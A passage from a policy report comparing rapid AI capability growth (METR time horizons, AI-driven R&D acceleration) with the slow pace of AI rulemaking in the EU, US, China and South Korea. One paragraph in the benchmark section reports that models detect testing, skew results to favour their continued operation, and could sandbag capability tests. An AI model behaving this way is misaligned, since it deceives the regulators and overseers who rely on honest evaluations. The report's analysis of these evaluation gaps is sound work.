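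The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons themselves to uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses the trend with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changes by less than 10% under every variation. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 hours or 92.

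A steady doubling time also doesn't mean that AI improves by a steady amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no existing measure of AI ability has equal units, as the Celsius scale does. If so, nobody can strictly say that AI is improving exponentially. But governments mostly need to know that agents now finish jobs that no agent could finish a year ago, and the evidence for this doesn't depend on whether progress is exponential.

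An ordinary benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, can only tell models apart while they score in the middle of its range. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* points out that a very good model and an extremely good one both score 100%. Models now pass through the middle so quickly that a single benchmark can't show a long-run trend. Researchers can write harder tests, but *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that the cost keeps rising. One set of graduate-level science questions cost about $100,000, which shocked many academics in 2024. If a task takes a professional 40 hours at $100 an hour, having two people attempt it costs $8,000, and a hundred such tasks cost $800,000, not including the cost of testing models.

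Models can also detect that they are being tested. The UN panel reports that leading systems are getting better at this, and at producing misleading results that would favour their continued operation. If a model followed its safety instructions only when the files it was given looked artificial, it would get a good safety score, and a regulator relying on that score would learn little about how the model behaves in a real company. If a model deliberately did badly on capability tests, AI progress would look slower than it is.

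Other gaps in the tests make AI progress look faster than it is. Developers train models heavily on problems that a computer can mark, mainly in programming and mathematics, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a clear acceleration since 2024 on several measures, but warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are hard to check. METR's November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that METR's staff judged none of the new AI evaluations designed by models to be useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

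### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, which might make the next models arrive sooner. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026.

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on test scores, computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The access was unusual, but Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR could not freely explore Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

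The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because it tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, but it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

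METR guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training computation is not the explanation. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the removals mean legislators have to trust METR's judgement on a question that is very important to the timing of a law.

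Tadepalli (2026) raises a serious objection to the 80% figure in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Research needs computation to test ideas as well as researchers to think of them, so a company whose researchers suddenly have more ideas has good reason to buy more computation for experiments. Allowing for such purchases cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's confidence about training computation doesn't fully answer this objection, since running experiments is a separate use of chips. On both accounts, progress has sped up, but the policy implications differ. If progress depends on experiments, a government could slow it by limiting the computation available for them.

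Simpler measures of the speed-up are less reliable. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain. Staff surveys are no more reliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's survey of employees gave little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In an experiment METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had actually made them 19% slower.

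A controlled trial avoids that problem. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot covered a single task and compared two models with each other, not AI with no AI. Still, a speed-up of 1.8 times from replacing a model only months old makes METR's larger estimate easier to believe.

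The assessment also shows how late outsiders learn of such developments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day in November, agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned this almost four months after mid-July, which is longer than the time horizon takes to double at the current rate.

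### Could years of progress fit into months?

If AI speeds up AI research, better AI may speed it up further. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports that some economic models predict this could compress many years of progress into months. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, extends the argument to technology in general. Training a human scientist takes decades, but a company can copy an AI researcher as often as its computers allow. Total research effort could therefore grow far faster than it ever has, fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. This might produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less.

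If AI sped up change, governments would have trouble keeping pace because people would not think, negotiate or vote any faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine the events of the past hundred years squeezed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis, which lasted 13 days, would be over in about 31 hours, and the leaders would still need to sleep during that time. Governments would face hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession, with a tenth of the time to understand each situation.

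METR's finding brings this scenario closer, but a twofold speed-up is still far from a tenfold one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates what even a doubling requires. AI improves through better methods and more training computation. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. Doubling the total from two units to four while computation still contributes one requires three from better methods, so they must come three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, the speed-up is the square root of the increase in labour, so tripling the pace takes nine times the labour.

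Cotra allows for uncertainty about the inputs and gets a range of four to nine times. Because the easiest ideas are found first, the figure today might be about ten. This is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but surveys of this kind have been badly wrong before. The calculation also assumes that computation for experiments did not speed up, which Tadepalli disputes.

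The best-known objection to the whole scenario is based on the same square root. When labour is plentiful and computation is scarce, extra ideas have to wait for chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, infers that a doubling from added labour rules out the strongest version of the objection, in which a lack of computation would already have stopped the acceleration. He still thinks computation could plausibly become a bottleneck later, and he calls runaway acceleration far from inevitable. His inference is weaker if Anthropic also bought extra computation for experiments at the same time, because then nobody has yet observed the effect of added labour alone.

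Judgement could be another bottleneck. If models design evaluations that no researcher finds useful, people will still have to choose the direction of research, and they will become the slowest part of the process. Outside software, the limits Jones describes on physical experiments and regulatory approval are even stronger. A century of progress in a decade would require AI to speed up laboratories, factories and clinical trials, and so far the evidence of acceleration comes almost entirely from computer work. The narrower claim, that AI software could improve several times faster than it used to, is much better supported. That would be enough to cause governments trouble. If progress has doubled in speed, then in the three years it takes to pass a law, models will advance as much as they once would have in six.

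### Electricity took decades to change factories

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the leading case that society will have time to adjust. They argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms, households and public bodies. Methods can improve very fast, but diffusion happens only as fast as people and organisations change.

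They compare AI to the electrification of factories. A steam-powered factory had one big engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. When electric motors arrived, many owners replaced the engine with one large motor, left everything else where it was, and gained little. The large gains came around forty years after the first power stations. By then owners had put a small motor on each machine, laid out their buildings to suit the flow of work, and changed how they organised and trained their staff.

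Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will have to go through something similar, and that caution will slow it further where mistakes have serious consequences. A hospital can't let a model prescribe drugs just because it passes medical exams. Someone has to test it on the hospital's own patients, decide who is responsible for its mistakes and persuade the doctors to use it.

AI models can score well on tests and still fall short at useful work. In a recent example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra...*). The six included the two models that lead Epoch's capabilities index. Epoch's staff know AI unusually well, so an ordinary company would presumably find it even harder to replace its employees with AI.

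The electricity comparison is imperfect because factories had to buy motors and sometimes put up new buildings, while people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. But electrification was slow mostly because factories had to reorganise, and cheap access to AI doesn't do much to speed up reorganisation.

Even change that takes decades can be violent enough to overwhelm a particular government in a particular year. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, reject the idea of a sudden leap to superhuman machines. They describe AI as another stage in a long industrial revolution, which they say brought enormous shocks and was messier than anyone could have known.

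### A billion users

People have adopted AI very quickly by one measure. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. The internet reached a billion users about 15 years after the World Wide Web began, and electricity took decades to reach most households. The panel also notes that AI use is highly uneven, with poorer countries far behind.

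Counting users exaggerates how much has changed. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI. Most of them used it rarely, so it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours, enough to raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point. Personal computers spread more slowly, but they were expensive and a chatbot can be free, so the comparison doesn't prove that society now absorbs technology faster.

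Those survey figures are more than two years old, and use has deepened since, at least among programmers. Anthropic reports that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025. Users of its own agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. These users chose the product, and programming suits AI unusually well because the work is already digital and a computer can test the result. Programming shows how fast AI can spread when there are few obstacles, but nursing or construction will probably take much longer.

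### What has happened to jobs?

The two best-known studies of AI and employment seem to contradict each other. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, a large American payroll company, to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. Their employment fell by about 15% after late 2022, relative to that of young workers in less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations had no such fall.

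In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official records of pay and hours. Their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, found that AI's effects on both were close to zero and ruled out average changes of more than a percent or two. Workers who used AI said it saved them about 3% of their time.

Both findings could be right. The Danish result is an average over workers of all ages, most of whom already had jobs. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners, the first people to lose out are those who don't get hired, and an average over established workers will barely show it. Labour markets also differ between the two countries. Proving that AI was the cause is harder in the American study, because technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and interest rates rose sharply in 2022.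 The study compares workers within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks that hit a whole company but not of those that hit its junior programmers in particular.

National statistics can't yet show whether AI is harming particular groups of workers. Suppose young workers in exposed jobs make up 2% of the workforce. If their employment fell by 15% and none of those who lost jobs found other work, total employment would fall by only 0.3%, which ordinary swings in the economy could easily hide. The muted effects that Korinek and colleagues reported in American and other macroeconomic data in 2026 are therefore compatible with real harm to one group, but not with the claim that AI has already replaced office workers on a mass scale.

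This part of the evidence is fairly reassuring for governments. Unemployment among young graduates is serious, and a bad start can damage a career for years, but officials can track it in monthly data and respond with training, benefits or hiring subsidies. The main risk is that AI becomes good enough to replace experienced workers much faster than firms have reorganised in the past.

### One capable user is enough

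Much of the dispute about speed comes from confusing effects that depend on wide adoption with effects that don't. AI raises a country's productivity only if many firms adopt it and reorganise around it, so the gains can come no faster than adoption does. A cyberattack, however, needs just one capable model and one person willing to misuse it. The attacker doesn't have to retrain a workforce, win over cautious managers or get a regulator's approval, so the forty years that electrification took are no guide to how long an attack will take to prepare.

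The UN panel says that criminals already use AI to help with cyberattacks, and that more capable systems may let novices do harm in fields from fraud to biotechnology. Developers have begun to hold back models that exceed their own risk thresholds, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos in 2026. Automated AI research doesn't depend on AI being widely adopted, because it takes place inside a handful of companies that are keen to use their own tools. Progress could therefore speed up greatly while most offices still use AI for simple tasks such as editing emails.

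Narayanan and Kapoor argue, reasonably, that people who want to misuse AI face obstacles too. An attacker with a good model still has to get into a real network and avoid detection, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials and laboratory skill. These obstacles make the danger smaller than a list of model capabilities would suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses first, and they would rather strengthen those defences than try to build a model that nobody can misuse.

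But slow adoption, which gives workers time to adjust to AI, also leaves their employers exposed to attacks that use it. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maker can write a fix within days, but the fix protects only the organisations that install it. An attacker needs to find just one organisation that hasn't, and a hospital that takes three years to adopt a new system is unlikely to install security updates quickly.

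## How long do governments take to make rules for AI?

The argument's third premise, that public institutions respond slowly, is the easiest to check because laws are dated. Most of the figures below measure the time from a rule's first full public draft to the day it came into force. Both the start and end points are debatable, because officials may work for years before they publish a draft, and a law can be in force for years before anyone has to obey it.

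### Thirty-nine months for the EU AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, sorting AI systems by their intended use. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, put duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and leave most other AI alone. Nineteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which has no single intended use. National governments had already noticed that the proposal didn't account for such systems. In December 2022 they agreed on a text with an article on general-purpose AI, but put off deciding what the duties would be.

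The European Parliament drafted its own rules for such models in 2023. Negotiators reached a deal that December, after a late dispute over rules for the most capable models. Legal editing, translation and formal votes took almost eight more months. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

Companies did not have to do anything on that day, because the duties start in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and the duties on developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The high-risk duties, which were the core of the original proposal, were due to start in August 2026, or in August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as toys and lifts.

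The EU then postponed these duties. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The final text, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, moved the start dates to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products. According to its preamble, the technical standards and the national authorities that would supervise companies were both behind schedule. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the old deadlines. If the new dates hold, the duties on stand-alone systems will begin six years and seven months after the Commission proposed them, and just over five years after the release of ChatGPT.

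The EU was quicker with frontier models, whose developers had legal duties 32 months after ChatGPT appeared. The Omnibus did not postpone those duties, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026. National regulators got their enforcement powers in the same month, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that in practice enforcement can start only once a member state has set up its authority.

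The Omnibus took eight months to go from proposal to entry into force. It also added new bans, including one on AI systems that generate nude images of real people without their consent. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, gives December 2026 as the starting date. So the EU can get from a proposal to a binding duty in about a year, at least on a narrow subject.

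### Congress has drafts and the states have laws

The United States has no federal statute on frontier models. At the end of 2025, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Its sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025, and the president signed it four months later.

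Rules for frontier models have taken longer. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Seven weeks later they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called fast for Congress on any subject. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

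By early December there were three serious proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model is released. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and is the only one with a Republican sponsor.

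None of the three bills has become law, and sponsors would have to reintroduce any still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the SAFE AI Act passed, the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the act's other measures would start only after 18 months.

The White House has been faster. In April 2026 Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" afterwards in an administration that had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. By 2 June an executive order had asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). A second order and an accord with the industry followed on 29 September,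 when the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). On 3 December officials and company leaders agreed the first deadlines under the accord, including an end-of-month deadline for hiring external safety auditors.

That is about two months from the alarm to the first response, and eight months to the first deadlines. The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law. But in practice companies may have less freedom. Hashim and his co-authors think the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

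The binding American rules specifically for frontier models come from the states. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, about six months after its introduction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September, arguing among other things that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The bill's author introduced SB 53 in January 2025. Newsom signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law, and its requirements are due to take effect in January 2027.

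Federal politicians have repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In May 2025 the House voted for a ten-year ban on enforcing them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The June 2026 draft bill included a three-year override, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes as focused on state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. Stan (2026) reported that in September Senate negotiators were working on another draft that would have overridden state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models.

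Bullock considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it would override so much state law. By December the politics had changed, and none of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. If the ten-year ban had passed in 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, and the country would have had no binding rules for frontier models while Congress worked on its drafts.

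### China and South Korea

China's internet regulator published draft measures on generative AI in April 2023 and issued the final version in July. The measures took effect on 15 August, four months after the draft. These were delegated rules, so no legislature had to vote on them. China is not obviously faster than other countries at passing statutes. The State Council put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, but China had not passed one by the end of 2025.

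South Korea's framework act is a better comparison for the EU's because it covers AI in general. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024 by merging 19 bills filed since that year's election, and it took effect in January 2026, roughly a year and a half after the first of those bills. But members of the previous Assembly had been filing AI bills since 2020, and those lapsed when its term ended. Counted from 2020, South Korea took about five and a half years, longer than the EU. The starting point also matters for California, though the difference is smaller. SB 53 took 12 months by itself and 23 months counted from SB 1047.

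### Slow rules are older than AI

Governments were just as slow with much simpler subjects. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the 58 significant standards that OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, issued between 1981 and 2010. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) found that these took 93 months on average from the first public sign of work to the final rule. The quickest took 15 months, and the slowest, on scaffolding at construction sites, took 19 years. The average from published proposal to final rule was 39 months, the same as for the EU AI Act, so a rule made by an agency under delegated powers can take as long as a statute.

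Even these averages understate how long OSHA takes to issue a standard, because they leave out standards it had not finished. It began work on a standard for silica dust in 1997 and did not issue it until 2016.

However, OSHA takes 50% longer to set a standard than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and two to five times as long as other federal rule-makers, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. If those ratios apply to OSHA's 93-month average, the EPA takes about five years and the others take one and a half to four.

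OSHA took an average of 70 months to issue a standard in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s and 91 in the 2000s. These figures do not support Marchant's suspicion that the legal system is slowing down. Deadlines seem to speed up the process. The nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took 55 months on average, about half as long as the rest. The comparison isn't quite fair, since Congress also excused OSHA from some of the usual procedures for at least three of the nine.

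| Rule | First proposal | Adoption | In force | Months from proposal to force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, generative AI measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | 4 |
| EU, Digital Omnibus on AI | November 2025 | July 2026 | July 2026 | 8 |
| China, "deep synthesis" rules | January 2022 | November 2022 | January 2023 | 11 |
| California, SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 |
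| South Korea, AI framework act | Mid-2024 | December 2024 | January 2026 | About 19 |
| New York, RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 (due) | 22 |
| EU, AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2024 | 39 |
| EU, AI Act's high-risk duties | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 (due to apply) | 79 and 87 |
| US, federal frontier statute | June 2026 (discussion draft) | None | None | None yet |
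| US, average OSHA standard, 1981–2010 | Varies | Varies | Varies | 39 (to final rule) |

### How far does AI move in 39 months?

Time horizons, the lengths of task that AI agents can complete, give one way to express these delays. If the horizon doubles every d months, then over T months it grows by a factor of

2^(T / d)

The EU's AI Act entered into force 39 months after it was proposed. If the length of tasks that AI agents can handle doubles every seven months, it doubles about 5.6 times in that period and grows roughly fifty-fold. If it doubles every four months, it doubles 9.75 times and grows almost 900-fold. Agents that could handle one-minute tasks on the day of the proposal would, by the time the Act entered into force, handle tasks of about 50 minutes in the first case and about 14 hours in the second.

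The seven-month figure better describes 2021 to 2024 because it is close to the long-run trend. If the recent pace continues, lawmakers who propose a law today would face something closer to the four-month figure.

Because the growth is exponential, halving the legislative delay reduces the growth factor to its square root. If the horizon doubles every four months, a law that took 19.5 months instead of 39 would take effect with the horizon about 30 times longer than when it was proposed. For a law that took 12 months, like SB 53, the horizon would be eight times longer. The 18-month wait in the SAFE AI Act would allow a 23-fold rise after Congress had passed the act.

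The length of the tasks a model can complete doesn't measure its social impact, so a fifty-fold rise in the time horizon does not mean fifty times as many lost jobs or cyberattacks. Many rules also don't depend on what models can do. An employer's duty to check its hiring software for bias, for example, makes as much sense for a 2026 model as for a 2021 one. The Commission's first draft didn't work because one product could serve thousands of purposes, which the time horizon doesn't measure.

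Lawmakers can also update a bill while they negotiate it. The negotiators who settled the AI Act in December 2023 had been using ChatGPT for a year, so the text was only about eight months out of date when it entered into force, even though 39 months had passed since it was proposed. The 39 months are a better measure of how long Europeans went without the law's protection. That delay matters more for irreversible harms, while an outdated text is mainly a problem for rules that name particular abilities or technologies.

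### Did the fast rules turn out well?

China regulated generative AI twice in quick succession. Its internet regulator issued the first rules on 25 November 2022, covering "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. ChatGPT appeared five days later. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats the rules as a striking example of rapid obsolescence, in which even the terminology was out of date within months.

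China's deep synthesis rules were incomplete, but their requirement that providers label synthetic content still made sense after ChatGPT, and the 2023 measures on generative AI refer back to it. The regulator added to the rules within nine months. It also improved the 2023 measures during drafting, despite a four-month timetable. The April draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of a language model could guarantee. The July version told providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it exempted research and products that the public can't use.

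China had binding rules for generative AI two years before the EU's duties on general-purpose models began, but the two sets of rules have different aims. Much of the Chinese text controls what chatbots may say, including a requirement to uphold "core socialist values". The EU requires developers to document their models and, for the most capable ones, to assess and reduce serious risks. China's speed is therefore weak evidence that it would be equally quick to deal with a danger such as a model that helps people make biological weapons.

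The EU's slowness in passing the AI Act helped, mostly by luck. If the EU had passed its 2021 proposal within 12 months, the law would have barely covered generative AI, which came into wide use soon afterward. But the EU could then have amended it. The Omnibus took eight months, so an amendment proposed in early 2023 might have been in force by the end of that year, before the actual Act was. That estimate is optimistic, because the Omnibus postponed duties, which is easier than agreeing on new ones.

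The AI law California passed, SB 53, is weaker than the failed SB 1047. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down fully and to hire outside auditors, and it would have let the state sue over catastrophic harm. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, and it requires frontier developers to report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus around safety frameworks of this kind. The leading companies were already publishing them voluntarily, which presumably made the law easier to pass. Still, turning that voluntary promise into a legal duty within a year was some progress. South Korea made a similar compromise by announcing that it would impose no fines for at least the first year after its act took effect.

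A rule made quickly can also fail in court. The fastest of the 58 standards in GAO's study was a 1989 update of the exposure limits for hundreds of hazardous substances. OSHA completed it in 15 months by handling the substances as a group. In 1992 an appeals court threw out the whole rule because OSHA had not shown the risk from each substance separately. Employers went back to the old limits, many of which dated from around 1970. Twenty years later, experts were still recommending that Congress let OSHA revise its outdated health standards as a group.

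## Why do governments take so long?

OSHA's chemical limits stayed out of date partly because judges demanded more evidence than the agency had, and partly because Congress left the law as it was. Most delays in rulemaking have several causes like these. A government could remove some of them with a bigger budget, but others are part of how constitutional government works.

### Many people can stop a law

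A veto point is political scientists' term for any stage at which someone can block a law. An American federal bill normally has to get through a committee and a floor vote in each chamber of Congress, and then the president has to sign it. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, so a party with a narrow majority needs help from its opponents.

A bill that is likely to pass each stage can still be unlikely to become law. If it has an 80% chance of passing each of five stages, and the chances are independent, it has a 33% chance of becoming law (0.8 to the fifth power). With eight stages, the chance is 17%. In practice the stages aren't independent, since a popular bill tends to do well at all of them. Sponsors can also try again after a defeat, but each new attempt takes time.

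In autumn 2026 Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, were trying to write an AI safety bill. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in late September that their talks were at a standstill. Cruz said that without agreement between the parties, the committee could not take up the bill until after the November election. Several committees also claim authority over AI and disagree about which should lead, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), which relays reporting by the New York Times. One senator has proposed a new select committee on AI, which would also require senators' agreement.

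Veto points can't fully explain the delay, because some laws clear the same ones quickly. Congress passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act within four months of its reintroduction, and the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus in about a fifth of the time it took to adopt the AI Act. In both cases legislators disagreed less, or had a deadline. Veto points slow laws by giving disagreement a chance to hold them up, so they add little delay when most people agree.

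### Has procedure frozen American rule-making?

After Congress passes a statute, an agency often has to write the detailed rules. The agency drafts a proposal, may have to send it to the White House for review, publishes it, invites public comments, answers the important ones and issues a final rule. Opponents can then sue, and judges check whether the agency stayed within its powers and explained its choices properly.

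Many legal scholars believe that these demands have "ossified" American rule-making. They argue that Congress, the White House and the courts have added so many requirements since the mid-1970s that agencies can't make necessary rules in a reasonable time. Some agencies abandon their proposals, and others avoid the process by issuing informal guidance. Thomas McGarity, a law professor, wrote the best-known statement of this thesis in 1992.

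*Testing the Ossification Thesis* (Yackee and Yackee, 2012) checked this against almost 2,800 proposals that the US Department of the Interior published between 1950 and 1990. After 1975, the department issued over 50% more rules a year and completed almost the same share of its proposals (88%, down from 89%), whereas the thesis predicts fewer rules and more abandoned proposals. Rules did take longer. The department finished about 90% of the earlier proposals within a year, but only 65% of the later ones, which took about two years to reach 90%. Fewer than 1% of all the rules took five years or more. *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking*, the Yackees' conference paper from the same year, looked at all federal agencies since 1983 and also found no sign of a general breakdown.

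Richard Pierce, a law professor who supports the ossification thesis, thinks the Yackees timed the wrong part of the process. They started counting when the department published a proposal, but courts have made agencies do so much preparation that a rule has to be nearly finished by then. In *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, Pierce (2014) says that studies counting the earlier work find a total of six to eight years. The OSHA figures support this point, because on average well over half the time it took to make a standard had passed before the proposal was published.

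Pierce also objects that most of the Interior Department's rules were uncontroversial, while the thesis concerns high-stakes rules. The evidence on high-stakes rules is mixed. In *Ossification's Demise?*, Johnson found that the Environmental Protection Agency generally finished its rules in one and a half to two years, and that those facing the strictest procedures didn't take much longer. But he warns that the agency may have avoided the full process for its most contentious rules, which would make its record look better than it was.

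Procedure probably adds little delay to routine rules but a good deal to expensive, disputed ones, which would include a binding safety rule for frontier models. Procedure can't explain why the United States has no such rule yet, though, because Congress has not told any agency to write one.

### The end of Chevron deference

Court review became stricter in 2024, at least formally. For forty years, federal judges had accepted an agency's reading of an unclear statute if it was reasonable, under a doctrine called Chevron deference. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in Loper Bright and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means.

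*What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* (Bullock, 2024) illustrates the difference with a case about electric motors. Congress had let the Department of Energy set efficiency standards for "small electric motors". The department applied its standards to motors of up to three horsepower, and manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above one horsepower wasn't small. The court found the statute unclear and the department's reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today the judge would have to decide which motors count as small.

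Bullock, writing just before the ruling, thought rules on AI would be especially vulnerable. Without a new law, agencies have to apply old statutes to a technology the drafters did not foresee. The Federal Trade Commission, for example, would rely on 1938 language about "unfair or deceptive" practices. He expected agencies to make fewer and less ambitious rules.

Early figures show that the Loper ruling has had some effect. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) examined 91 cases from the first 14 months and found that judges accepted the agency's reading in 57% of them, compared with over 70% in studies of the Chevron period. With so few cases, the 57% figure could be off by about ten points in either direction by chance. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which judges decided that Congress had meant to leave the choice to the agency. Congress could therefore protect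 a future AI regulator by expressly letting it define terms such as "frontier model", as Bullock suggested.

A much larger study, *Deference Realities* (2026), suggests that the doctrine may matter less than lawyers think. It covers about 500,000 published federal cases going back to 1875 and finds no consistent link between how much deference the law required and how often agencies won. Busy courts have practical reasons to defer whatever the doctrine, and judges who care about a case can usually find a way to reach the result they prefer. The study also explains that win rates could hide a real effect, because agencies that respond to stricter courts by writing more cautious rules may win just as often. That caution could still slow rulemaking, since lawyers who expect a sceptical judge will spend longer on a proposal before they publish it.

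### Developers know more than governments do

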